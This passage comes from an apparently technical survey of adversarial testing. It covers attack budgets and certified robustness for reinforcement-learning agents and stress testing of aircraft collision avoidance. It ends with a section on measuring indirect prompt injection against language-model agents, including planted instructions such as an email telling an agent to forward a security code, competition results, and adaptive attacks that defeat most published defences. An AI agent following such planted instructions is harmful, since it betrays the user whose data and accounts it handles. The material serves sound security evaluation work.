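The result for WocaR is surprising at first because every gradual disturbance also satisfies the ordinary per-step limit, so the true worst case under the gradual limit can't be worse than under the per-step limit. Yet when Liang and colleagues relaxed $\bar\epsilon$ beyond 0.02, giving the adversary more freedom, the WocaR agent's score went up. With a perfect search, the score would have fallen or stayed the same.

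The likely explanation is that the adversary learned better when it had fewer options. Liang and colleagues suggest that narrowing the choices can make a harmful attack easier to find, as long as the remaining choices include one. An adversary that can't change direction quickly can easily discover a steady push to one side. The ordinary adversary could have made the same push, but it had to find it among many erratic alternatives.

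So the WocaR agent wasn't robust under the ordinary per-step limit either. It had learned to withstand the attacks that the search usually found. A tester who expects only gradual disturbances should still test with the gradual limit, but that limit is also useful for looking for failures that a test with the ordinary limit missed.

### Newer ways to limit the attacks

Work from 2025 and 2026 still uses both kinds of limit. *Sharpening the Spear* caps the number of attacked steps, using the same basic formula as Lin and colleagues. It also gives later damage less weight, which encourages the adversary to succeed early and in few steps. One reason to attack rarely is to save computing time when training agents to defend themselves. *CIVA*, published a year later, alters every frame once the attack has begun.

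*Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) limits the average cost of an attack instead of counting steps. In its example, the world follows one of two sets of transition probabilities, each equally likely, and the adversary can make the agent mistake one for the other. If the mistakes cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ and the adversary causes them with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, its budget requires

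$$\tfrac{1}{2}p_1c_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}p_2c_2 < B.$$

The agent's loss grew with the budget $B$ until $B$ reached 0.711, where the loss was about 44 percent of the highest value the agent could expect without an attack. Larger budgets did not increase the loss. As with relative entropy, a limit on the average constrains the adversary less than a cap on every run.

A global budget can also apply to training, before the agent starts to act. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, and lets the attacker divide one total among the records instead of applying the same limit to each. The paper argues that this makes the attack harder to detect, because the altered records can stay closer to the normal range of the data. This budget covers only the training data, so it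 doesn't determine how many wrong decisions the agent will make during a run.

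## Guarantees that hold for a total disturbance over the whole run

Attacking an agent can only give an upper limit on its worst-case value. A certificate is a proven lower limit that holds against every adversary within a given budget, including those no tester has thought of.

Kumar and colleagues certify the result of a whole run. In their method, policy smoothing, the agent adds random noise to every observation before it chooses an action. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The adversary adds its own disturbances to the observations, and its budget is global: the square root of the sum of all their squares, or Euclidean norm, may be at most $B$. If the noisy agent succeeds with probability at least $p$ when nobody interferes, it succeeds against any such adversary with probability at least

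$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big).$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 1.28. With $B = 0.5\sigma$, the guarantee is $\Phi(1.28 - 0.5) = \Phi(0.78)$, or about 0.78.

### Why the proof for a single image breaks down

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had proved the same formula for image classifiers in 2019. The noisy versions of an image can be pictured as a round cloud of points, which an attack of length $B$ moves without changing its shape. A classifier that is right on 90 percent of the original cloud loses the most accuracy if all its errors lie on the side the attack pushes towards. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, shows that the worst boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and at right angles to the push. That boundary is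 $1.28\sigma$ from the centre of the original cloud. After a push of $0.5\sigma$, it is $0.78\sigma$ from the centre of the moved cloud.

In a run, the adversary can choose its second disturbance after seeing the agent's first action, which reveals something about the first noise. Suppose the adversary pushes the second observation up if the first noise was positive and down if it was negative. Half of the cloud then moves up and half moves down, so the result is no longer a shifted copy of the original cloud, and the argument about a flat boundary doesn't apply.

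### Moving the whole attack to the first step

Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the adaptive adversary with a much simpler one. They first show that an adversary gains nothing by choosing at random, and that the bound stays valid if they let the adversary use its whole budget. Then they work backwards from the last step.

At the last step, the earlier disturbances determine how much budget remains. Only the length of a disturbance matters in a round cloud, so the proof can turn the last disturbance to point in a fixed direction. The last disturbance then no longer depends on the latest noise, and the noise on the last two steps forms a round cloud again, so the proof can merge the two disturbances into one on the earlier step. If their lengths are 3 and 4, the merged disturbance has length $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ and uses the same budget as the two together. Repeating this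 argument merges all the disturbances into one at the first step.

Kumar and colleagues call the result the structured adversary. It changes one number in the first observation by $B$ and does nothing for the rest of the run. The distribution it produces is a shifted copy of the original, so the formula for images applies.

The lemma covers the worst case over all games and agents with the same noisy success rate $p$, so it doesn't mean that an attacker should strike at the first step. In Pong, for example, the ball may be nowhere near the paddle then. Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game that reaches this worst case, in which the agent wins if the first number in its noisy observation is below a threshold. The formula is exact for that game, so improving it requires more information than $p$.

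An adaptive adversary therefore has the same guarantee as a committed one here, although it may still do more harm in a particular game.

### What the guarantee requires

The noise must be independent at each step and equally large in every direction, and the run must end after a finite number of steps. The tester must define success as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the total reward reaches 100. The adversary must stay within $B$ on every run, not just on average. The next state may depend on the whole past, and the agent may have memory.

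The guarantee also requires the adversary to choose each disturbance before it sees that step's noise. Suppose the agent loses if any of 100 noisy readings crosses a line, and without an attack it wins 90 percent of its runs. An adversary with $B = 0.5\sigma$ that saw the noise first could wait for a reading just short of the line and push it over. The agent would then win about 60 percent of its runs, below the guaranteed 78 percent.

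Finally, the guarantee covers the agent with noise, which may play worse than the original. More noise makes $B/\sigma$ smaller but usually lowers $p$ too. Here is a made-up example in which doubling the noise reduces the success rate from 90 to 80 percent:

| Noise | No attack | $B = 0.5$ | $B = 2$ | $B = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 1$ | 90% | 78% | 24% | 0.01% |
| $\sigma = 2$ | 80% | 72% | 44% | 5% |

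The agent with less noise has the better guarantee for a small budget and the worse one for a large budget. A tester who compares two smoothed agents at a single budget $B$ can easily miss this reversal.

### The square root of the number of steps

We can also use the formula for a per-step budget. If the adversary may disturb each of $T$ steps by at most $\epsilon$, the squares add up to at most $T\epsilon^2$, so the total norm is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{T}$. With $p = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.5\sigma$, the guarantee falls quickly as the run gets longer:

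| Steps | Total norm | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.5\sigma$ | 0.78 |
| 4 | $1\sigma$ | 0.61 |
| 16 | $2\sigma$ | 0.24 |
| 100 | $5\sigma$ | 0.0001 |

Some agents do fail as badly as the last figure suggests, even though a total of $5\sigma$ also allows one huge disturbance that the per-step adversary could never make. One example is an agent that collects 100 noisy readings and makes one decision at the end, which is right if their average is below a threshold. Averaging reduces the noise to $\sigma/10$ but does not reduce a steady push of $0.5\sigma$ on every reading, which is now five standard deviations of the average. If this agent succeeds 90 percent of the time when not attacked, it succeeds about once in 10,000 runs under this attack. So no better conversion exists for agents in general, though a particular agent may do far better than its guarantee.

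To keep the guarantee of 0.78 over 100 steps, the tester has to lower the cap on each step to $B/\sqrt{T}$, which is $0.05\sigma$ here.

### Four tasks and a longer game

Many tasks have scores rather than just success or failure. For these, Kumar and colleagues apply the formula to the probability of reaching each score. Suppose a noisy agent earns at least 1 point in 95 percent of runs and 2 points in 70 percent, for an average of 1.65. With $B = 0.5\sigma$, the guaranteed probabilities are 87 and 51 percent, so the guaranteed average is about 1.38.

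The tester also has to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of runs. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 runs and 95 percent confidence, for which their inequality for scores subtracts about 1.4 percentage points from each estimated probability. Even a score that the agent reached in every run is therefore assigned a probability of at most 98.6 percent, and the guaranteed probability of reaching it under attack drops below one half once $B$ exceeds about $2.2\sigma$.

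They tested four tasks:

- Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart
- Mountain Car, where a car must get up a hill within 999 steps
- Freeway, cut off after 250 steps
- a short version of Pong that ends after one goal, typically about 100 steps

In Pong and Cartpole, the smoothed agent's guaranteed average score against any adversary was higher than the average an ordinary agent achieved under one attack, which saved its budget for steps where a wrong action looked damaging. This is a strong result because the guarantee is a proved worst case, while a better attack could only lower the ordinary agent's score.

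A similar attack on the smoothed agents did much less damage than the certificates allow. Kumar and colleagues say it isn't clear whether the certificates are too cautious or the attack was too weak.

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which ends when one side scores 21 goals. The formula allows for a game in which one early disturbance ruins everything that follows, but in Pong each new goal is nearly a fresh start. An adversary that needs a budget of $b$ to win one goal needs $b\sqrt{21}$, or about $4.6b$, to win 21. To keep the same guarantee, the agent would need about 4.6 times as much noise, and it can't play with that much. The certificate was so weak that the ordinary agent's score under attack was higher than the smoothed agent's guaranteed score.

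### Certificates that work state by state

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certified agents against a per-step budget of $\epsilon$ on every observation. Their agents estimate the value of each available action and take the best one. For the main certificate, the agent averages these estimates over many noisy copies of the observation. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent's action can't change if the disturbance is smaller than

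$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big).$$

With $q_1 = 0.8$ and $q_2 = 0.6$, this certified radius is about $0.29\sigma$. More noise increases the factor in front, but it also makes the two actions harder to distinguish, so the best amount of noise depends on the task.

The radius gives only an indirect guarantee about the score. If $\epsilon$ is below the smallest radius on the run and the game involves no chance, the run doesn't change at all, so the score doesn't either. But a single fragile state can greatly weaken this guarantee. If 99 states have a radius of $\sigma$ and one has a radius of $0.01\sigma$, the guarantee holds only up to $0.01\sigma$, even if the action makes no difference in that state. Kumar and colleagues make this objection to earlier state-by-state certificates.

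*CROP* computes a guaranteed minimum score for the whole run in games without chance. For a given $\epsilon$, the radii determine which actions the adversary could cause in each state. A search follows all of these actions, then all those the adversary could cause in the resulting states, and so on. The guaranteed minimum is the lowest score at the end of any branch. The number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Two possible actions at each of 20 steps already give over a million runs. Wu and colleagues reduce the work by pruning branches and storing results for states they have already searched.

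They also have a certificate that treats the run as a whole, and it contains the square-root conversion. The $p$-th percentile of the noisy agent's score under attack is at least its percentile without an attack at

$$p' = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \epsilon\sqrt{T}/\sigma\big).$$

For 100 steps and $\epsilon = 0.1\sigma$, the median score under attack is at least the 16th percentile score of noisy runs without an attack. The proof applies to an adversary that chooses all its disturbances before the run. Kumar and colleagues' theorem gives the same bound for an adversary that adapts during the run.

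| Certificate | Adversary's budget | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Policy smoothing | Total norm $B$ over the run | Success rate or average score of the noisy agent |
| *CROP*, single state | $\epsilon$ on that observation | The same action in that state |
| *CROP*, search | $\epsilon$ at every step, no chance in the game | The lowest score on any run |
| *CROP*, percentile | $\epsilon$ at every step | A percentile of the noisy agent's score |

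Large radii at every step protect against both kinds of budget. If every radius is at least $0.29\sigma$, a per-step adversary with a smaller cap can't change any action, however long the run. A whole-run adversary with $B = \sigma$ can change at most 11 actions, because each change uses at least $(0.29\sigma)^2$ of the squared budget $\sigma^2$. A whole-run certificate doesn't offer the same protection on long runs, but it still works when some actions change and also covers agents with continuous actions, like the one in Mountain Car. Policy smoothing also needs less compute, since the agent draws noise only once per step.

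Wu and colleagues certified agents from nine training methods. On Freeway, the agents trained with RadialRL had the largest radii at every noise level up to 1. On Pong, most agents could tolerate noise of only about 0.01 to 0.03, and the search could guarantee a non-zero score only for small disturbances. The radii on Pong also rose and fell regularly during play. Some agents that scored the same under attack had very different certificates.

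### Certified methods in 2025 and 2026

Newer work has mostly tried to train agents that get better certificates. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) certify with policy smoothing, so their budget is the same total norm over the run. But during training they use the idea behind the state-by-state radius and reward the agent for a wide gap between its best and second-best actions. Widening the gap directly made the value estimates too high, so a second network learns the task in the usual way and the main network imitates its choices.

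The largest improvement was in a version of Cartpole where the agent sees five frames at a time. With $\sigma = 0.4$, the guaranteed score was about twice that of an agent trained with noise alone, for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. A run of Cartpole can last 200 steps, so even a budget of 1.0 covers an adversary that attacks at every step only if each disturbance is no larger than about 0.07. Training took roughly twice as long on most tasks.

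The gains on Atari games were smaller. In one-goal Pong, they were most noticeable for budgets from about 0.04 to 0.25, with pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 0.25 is too small to change every pixel of a single 84-by-84 frame by one 8-bit brightness level. The attack that Zhang and colleagues used on Pong changes pixels by up to one level in every frame. Its norm can reach 0.33 per frame and 3.3 over 100 frames. The latter is 33 times the larger noise level that Wang and colleagues tested, so policy smoothing guarantees essentially nothing against this attack.

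Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, also use a whole-run budget, but they certify a measure that penalises variable scores as well as low ones:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big], \qquad \beta < 0,$$

where $R$ is the total reward. This is the reward version of the formula that a fixed price on relative entropy produced in the economists' models. On Lunar Lander, Cartpole and a problem about when to replace a machine, agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher guarantees, even when the tester cared only about the average score. Too much caution in training lowered the guarantees again.

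Li and colleagues assume that the adversary disturbs only the first observation, and they cite Kumar and colleagues for this. But Kumar and colleagues proved that they could reduce the problem to such an adversary. For the Euclidean norm the difference seems harmless, because the earlier theorem covers disturbances at any step. It would matter for a budget that adds up, say, fourth powers. Spreading an attack evenly over 16 steps instead of one would then double its Euclidean norm without using more of the budget, and a certificate derived only for first-step attacks would not cover it.

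The Lunar Lander test uses noise of 0.05 and budgets of up to 1, which is 20 times the noise. The policy smoothing formula lowers a success rate of 99.9 percent to a guaranteed rate below one in a million when the budget is eight times the noise, so only budgets in the lower part of that range allow a useful guarantee.

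## Stress-testing aircraft collision avoidance by the likelihood of the whole failure

To certify an agent, a tester chooses a budget and works out how badly the agent can do within it. In adaptive stress testing, the tester instead defines a failure, and a search algorithm looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in it. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method to test ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

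### A price for every disturbance

The tester needs a simulator and a disturbance model, which gives the probability $p(x_t|s_t)$ of each disturbance $x_t$ when the simulator is in state $s_t$. A disturbance might be a gust of wind or a pilot's decision to turn. The search tries to solve

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_t p(x_t|s_t) \quad \text{with a failure at the end of the run.}$$

Learning algorithms usually add up rewards over a run, so Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, take logarithms and turn the condition into a final reward:

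$$\sum_t \log p(x_t|s_t) + \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure,} \\ -d & \text{if it doesn't.} \end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a bonus of zero or more, and $d$ measures how far the run stayed from failure. Every failure earns the same bonus, so after finding one, the search looks for a more likely failure rather than a more severe one.

The formula gives each disturbance a penalty of $-\log p$ and adds up the penalties over the run. Like the economists' penalty on entropy, it doesn't cap the total. An ordinary step with a probability of 0.95 adds 0.05, a disturbance with a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0, and one with a probability of 1 in a million adds 13.8. The total penalty for the most likely failure is also the smallest global budget that would let an adversary cause a failure, so the tester doesn't have to choose a budget beforehand.

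In 2015 Lee and colleagues first wrote the method with an infinite penalty for every run without a failure. The search then had no way to distinguish aircraft that passed 200 feet apart from aircraft that passed two miles apart, so it was little better than random sampling. For ACAS X they instead used the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. (*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) gives the infinite penalty for ACAS X, but this conflicts with both earlier papers.)

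This graded penalty lets the search trade distance against likelihood. If $R_E$ is zero and $d$ is in feet, passing one foot closer offsets a drop in likelihood by a factor of about 2.7. A failure still scores higher than a miss of 150 feet unless the failure is less likely by a factor of more than $10^{65}$.

### One freak gust or five mild ones

Suppose a drone takes ten steps to land and can fail in two ways. One freak gust, with a probability of 1 in a million, would bring it down. Five mild gusts, each with a probability of 0.05, would also bring it down. The probability of mild gusts at five given steps is $0.05^5$, or about 3 in 10 million.

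| Rule | Freak gust (price 13.8) | Five mild gusts (price 15.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely failure | returned | not returned |
| One disturbance in the whole run | found | missed |
| Nothing rarer than 1 in 100 at any step | missed | found |

The ordinary steps add less than 0.5 to either total. The likelihood search and the limit of one disturbance both lead to the freak gust here, but the limit would exclude the mild gusts however common they were. The likelihood search would return the mild gusts if each had a probability of 7 percent, because five of them would then be more likely than the freak gust.

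If each weakness belonged to a different drone, the rule would also decide which drone looked safer. The drone that fails only after five mild gusts would pass the test with one disturbance and fail the test with a limit at every step. The other drone would fail the first test and pass the second.

### Choosing the seeds

The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied an ACAS X prototype as a compiled program whose internal memory the researchers couldn't read, so the search couldn't save the simulation's state and reload it. Instead, it chose seeds, the numbers that determine the output of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search could return to any moment by starting again and replaying the seeds.

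The algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a branching record of the seeds it has tried. It favours those that led to high rewards, gives some extra weight to those it has tried less often, and gradually adds new ones. When a run goes past the recorded seeds, the algorithm picks the rest at random. After each run, it updates its reward estimates and keeps the best run so far.

In the ACAS X tests, the sensors had no noise, and the only random disturbances were the pilots' flying decisions. Once a pilot received an instruction, the simulated aircraft continued as before for five seconds and then followed the instruction exactly. If the instruction changed, the delay was three seconds. Each run lasted up to 50 seconds. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

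### What went wrong in the simulated sky

Lee and colleagues tested encounters between two and three aircraft, then compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was due to replace:

| Failure sought | Starting situations | Simulated runs for each | Situations with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails but TCAS doesn't | 2,700 | 3,000 | 10 |
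| TCAS fails but ACAS X doesn't | 2,700 | 3,000 | 22 |

The two-aircraft situations came from a statistical model of radar data covering US airspace. For three-aircraft situations, the simulator spaced the aircraft evenly around a circle and pointed them all at its centre.

The 18 percent in the first row is the share of starting situations from which the search found a route to a near collision, not a failure rate. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated about six million encounters with a later prototype, about 1 in 5,700 ended in a near collision. For the other 82 starting situations, nobody knows whether a failure was impossible or the search missed it. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, the search found more near collisions as the time increased, while random sampling found none.

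Several of the two-aircraft failures depended on timing. In one, a pilot received an instruction to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot responded, so the climb began from below the other aircraft. In others, a pilot flew hard against the instruction before responding to it, turned unusually fast, or suddenly climbed or dived towards an aircraft that was about to pass safely.

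Most failures had several causes. In the crossing example, the aircraft were also turning towards each other, and one had made two vertical manoeuvres before the warning. A test limited to one disturbance would probably have missed failures like this, and a strict limit at every step might have excluded the most violent manoeuvres. Because the search penalised each disturbance instead of imposing these limits, it could find both kinds of failure.

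The three-aircraft tests exposed a coordination problem. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so an aircraft can receive conflicting messages from the other two. It then normally stays level while the others go around it. In the failures, all three received conflicting messages and got the same instruction, so they kept approaching each other without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, and the teams for both systems were working on it.

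### Two systems on the same seeds

For the comparison with TCAS, Lee and colleagues ran a separate simulator for each system, in parallel and with the same seeds. They had described this extension in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. The search received a reward when the system under test failed and an equal penalty when TCAS failed. It also received more reward when the aircraft passed close together under the tested system but stayed far apart under TCAS.

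ACAS X tends to warn pilots later than TCAS. This avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast, which caused some of ACAS X's failures. TCAS sometimes reversed its instructions at a bad moment. In one run, the aircraft crossed in altitude three times because the pilots' delayed responses kept bringing them back together.

Lee and colleagues report 28 failing runs for ACAS X and 39 for TCAS, and note that the difference agrees with random simulations, in which ACAS X is safer. But they kept the ten best runs from each starting situation, and these can be minor variations of one another, so the number of situations that led to failure is a better measure. The gap is wider by that measure, with 10 situations for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS.

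### From cockpits to crossings

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to self-driving cars, using deep reinforcement learning to find disturbances to a car's surroundings that led to a collision. In *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, Corso (2021) tested a rule-based driving policy at a crosswalk with a pedestrian and at a T-junction with several vehicles. The search becomes harder as more road users can cause a collision. The Stanford AI Lab describes making it manageable by pairing the tested car with one other road user at a time, solving each small problem, combining the solutions with a neural network, and refining the result in the full scene.

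Moss adapted the method to systems that give a reward only at the end of a run and used it to test software that predicts an aircraft's path for a commercial flight management system. NASA has released an open-source version of the method called AdaStress.

The method's developers also helped write *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues), a textbook that brings together ways of testing safety-critical systems from several disciplines. A free version was already in use when a talk at JuliaCon (2025) applied the book's methods to a two-aircraft collision problem. MIT Press has scheduled the hardback for about 10 November 2026.

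### The most likely run may not be the most common failure

The search ranks individual runs, but the same kind of failure can happen in many slightly different runs. In the drone example, the freak gust can come at any of ten steps, while five mild gusts can be spread over those steps in 252 ways. Freak gusts therefore bring the drone down on about 1 landing in 100,000 and mild gusts on about 6 in 100,000, yet the search returns the freak gust.

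Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, raise this problem and warn about the numbers attached to each run. The value of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$ for the altitude-crossing failure above is a probability density, not a probability, so its size depends on the units. Measuring one speed in feet per second instead of metres per second would divide the density of a 40-step run by more than $10^{20}$. This factor grows with the length of the run, so the choice of units could alter which failure the search returns.

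These densities are also a poor way to compare systems. Among the failures that Lee and colleagues describe from the comparison of ACAS X with TCAS, the highest density is $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$ for ACAS X and $8.4 \times 10^{-9}$ for TCAS. Ranking the systems by these values would favor TCAS, although ACAS X had 17 to 54 percent fewer near collisions in large random simulations.

Lipkis and Agogino address this by taking a failure that the search has found and running many new simulations with disturbances centred on it. They weight each run by how likely it is under the original model compared with the shifted one, to estimate the probability of that kind of failure. They report that this needed far fewer runs than random sampling in a simulated landing in gusty wind. They caution that the estimate tends to be too low, because the new runs may stay close to one kind of failure. For example,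 simulations centred on the drone's freak gust could easily miss the mild gusts.

*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) presents a method that samples from the whole range of failures instead of looking for the single most likely one. The method calculates how small changes in the disturbances affect the run, so it needs access to the system's equations. The tester couldn't use it on a compiled program like the ACAS X prototype.

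### If the disturbance model is wrong

All these methods rely on the disturbance model, which is the main objection to adaptive stress testing. If the model gives a disturbance the wrong probability, the search weights it wrongly. The drone's mild gusts have a probability of 5 percent in the model, but the most likely failure changes once this rises above about 6.3 percent. Correlation between gusts can matter even more. If each mild gust is followed by another half the time, five in a row starting at a given step have a probability of about 1 in 320, rather than 3 in 10 million if the gusts were independent. The model can include this correlation only if the simulator's state records the last gust.

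A disturbance that the model leaves out has zero probability, so the search can never find a failure that depends on it. The ACAS X tests could not reveal failures caused by sensor noise or by a pilot who ignored an instruction altogether. They also overestimated the likelihood of sudden manoeuvres, because the simulator didn't include the effect of the alerts about nearby traffic that ACAS X gives pilots before any instruction. Those alerts should prevent some of these blunders. The search also ignored how likely the starting situation was. In one failure, Lee and colleagues could not tell how the aircraft would have got into their initial positions.

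One reply is that testers can base the model on data, as they did with the radar records. This helps most with ordinary flying, because there are few records of the rare manoeuvres the search tends to select. Lipkis and Agogino also point out that any adversary needs some limit to produce realistic failures, and testers often choose that limit by hand. A hand-picked limit is also an assumption about the world, and it is usually harder to check against data than a probability is.

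The model also matters more for judging how likely a failure is than for showing that it can happen. Engineers can use the seeds to replay each failure and decide whether it is plausible. The three-aircraft coordination problem was worth fixing regardless of the density the model assigned it. To rank failures or systems, the tester should repeat the search with different probabilities. If she isn't sure whether a mild gust has a probability of 5 or 7 percent, she should report both ways the drone can fail.

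## Testing language-model agents with one planted instruction or many

Aircraft testers can use radar records to estimate how often a pilot turns sharply. There is no comparable record of how often someone hides a malicious instruction in a web page, so people who test language-model agents can't easily rank attacks by likelihood. Instead, they limit what the attacker may do, which is in effect a budget.

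A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a web search, an email account or a code editor. The model reads the text each tool returns before deciding on the next call. The user's instructions are also text, and the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page, file or tool result to redirect the agent. For example, a user asks for a summary of her emails, and one of them contains an instruction to forward a security code. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the agent.

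### Three limits behind one success rate

Most tests report a success rate, the share of attacks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The rate depends on three limits:

- how many items the attacker may plant in one run
- whether the attacker may adapt to the agent's replies
- how many attempts the tester makes across runs

The number of planted items is the adversary's budget within the run. One item in the whole run is a global budget, and one item in every tool result is a per-step budget. The number of attempts is the search budget.

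Adapting can mean that the attacker changes later items during the run, as an adaptive adversary does. More often, it means that a tester rewrites a failed attack and restarts the agent from the beginning, which improves the search for a successful attack but doesn't let the attacker react during a run.

### Twenty tool calls

Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls, and an item planted in any one of the results redirects it with probability 2 percent. One planted item then succeeds in 2 percent of runs. If the attacker plants an item in every result and the calls are independent, the success rate is

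$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{20} \approx 0.33.$$

A tester could report 2 percent or 33 percent for the same agent. With 200 calls, the second figure would be 98 percent.

Real agents are unlikely to be equally vulnerable at every call. The agent above is Agent A. Suppose a second agent, Agent B, follows a planted instruction 15 percent of the time at one call and 0.5 percent of the time at each of the other 19.

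| Planted items | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One, at a random call | 2% | 1.2% |
| One, at the weakest call | 2% | 15% |
| One at every call | 33% | 23% |

An attacker who has a single item and knows about B's weak call succeeds against B 15 percent of the time. A tester who places the item at random would report that B is safer, although B is much worse against this attacker. If the attacker always uses the weakest calls first, A is safer against up to ten items and B is safer against eleven or more.

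### When the calls aren't independent

The 33 percent assumes that each item succeeds or fails independently of the others. Suppose instead that one task in ten makes Agent A careless, and that each item succeeds 20 percent of the time on those tasks and never on the rest. A single item still works in 2 percent of runs on average, but planting items at all 20 calls now works in only about 10 percent.

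If the agent follows either all 20 planted instructions or none of them in any given run, planting 20 is no more effective than planting one. If it never follows more than one in the same run, the 20 probabilities add up to a 40 percent chance that it follows one.

The items can also affect one another. An agent that notices an attack may stop the task before it reaches later items. If Agent A obeys 2 percent of items, notices half of them and stops, and ignores the rest, then at least one of 20 items succeeds in less than 4 percent of runs. But an early item that does nothing by itself could make a later one more convincing, and the success rate could then exceed 40 percent. A tester therefore has to measure the success rate for many items directly, because she can't calculate it from the rate for one.

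### The same text in every slot

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the *AgentDojo* benchmark. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models on it to test whether security comparisons between models stay the same when the conditions change.

AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, which take up to 18 tool calls each. Pairing each task with each attacker's goal in the same environment gives 629 cases. The simulated data contain slots where an outsider could plausibly write something. The standard attack puts the same text into every slot that appears in the results of the tools the task needs. The attacker can therefore plant many copies of the text, but has to fix it in advance and gets one try.

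In 2024, this attack succeeded in 48 percent of cases against GPT-4o and 34 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much stronger models have since replaced both. In the Slack tasks, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded 92 percent of the time. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that this may be because the attacker controls a large part of what the tools return there. This is only a hint that more planted text does more harm, because the Slack tasks also have different goals and tools.

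Counting an attack as successful when at least one of four versions of the text worked raised the success rate against GPT-4o by about 10 percentage points, to about 58 percent. Each version had its own run, so this is a search budget of four.

### Public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long competition in which nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. Participants could message the agent, plant text in its data, or both. They saw its replies immediately and could try again as often as they liked. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 succeeded.

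Indirect attacks had a success rate of 27.1 percent and direct attacks 5.7 percent. These can't be rates per attempt, because 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only 3.4 percent, which is lower than both.

Zou and colleagues then kept 4,700 of the successful attacks as a benchmark, called ART, and tried them on 19 models. The models broke the rules in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most broke them in nearly all scenarios with ten. Every attack in the benchmark had already worked on some model, so even a single attempt relies on a lot of earlier searching.

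*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later competition with a much clearer attack budget. The attacker controls part of one email, file or web page, which the agent reads at a fixed point near the end of a prepared conversation. The agent then has one turn, in which it may call several tools. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent also hid it from the user. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

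Dziemian and colleagues make the questionable claim that their results are an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn. Their reason is that participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, which is more than most real attackers would know. But the rates average over skilled and unskilled people, and a small number of participants contributed a large share of the results. An expert with the same information could do better than the average, so the rates don't limit what the worst attacker could achieve.

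For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Participants could reuse an attack that had worked elsewhere, so this rise doesn't necessarily mean that they kept finding new weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, which still leaves attacks that differ by a few words. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large number of successful attacks may be repeats of one attack. Testers learn little from such repeats that they didn't learn from the first success.

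### An attacker who learns from failure

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against users who try to get forbidden answers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of attacks or a weak automated search. Nasr and colleagues let the attacker use the result of each attempt to improve the next, and most of the defences then failed more than 90 percent of the time.

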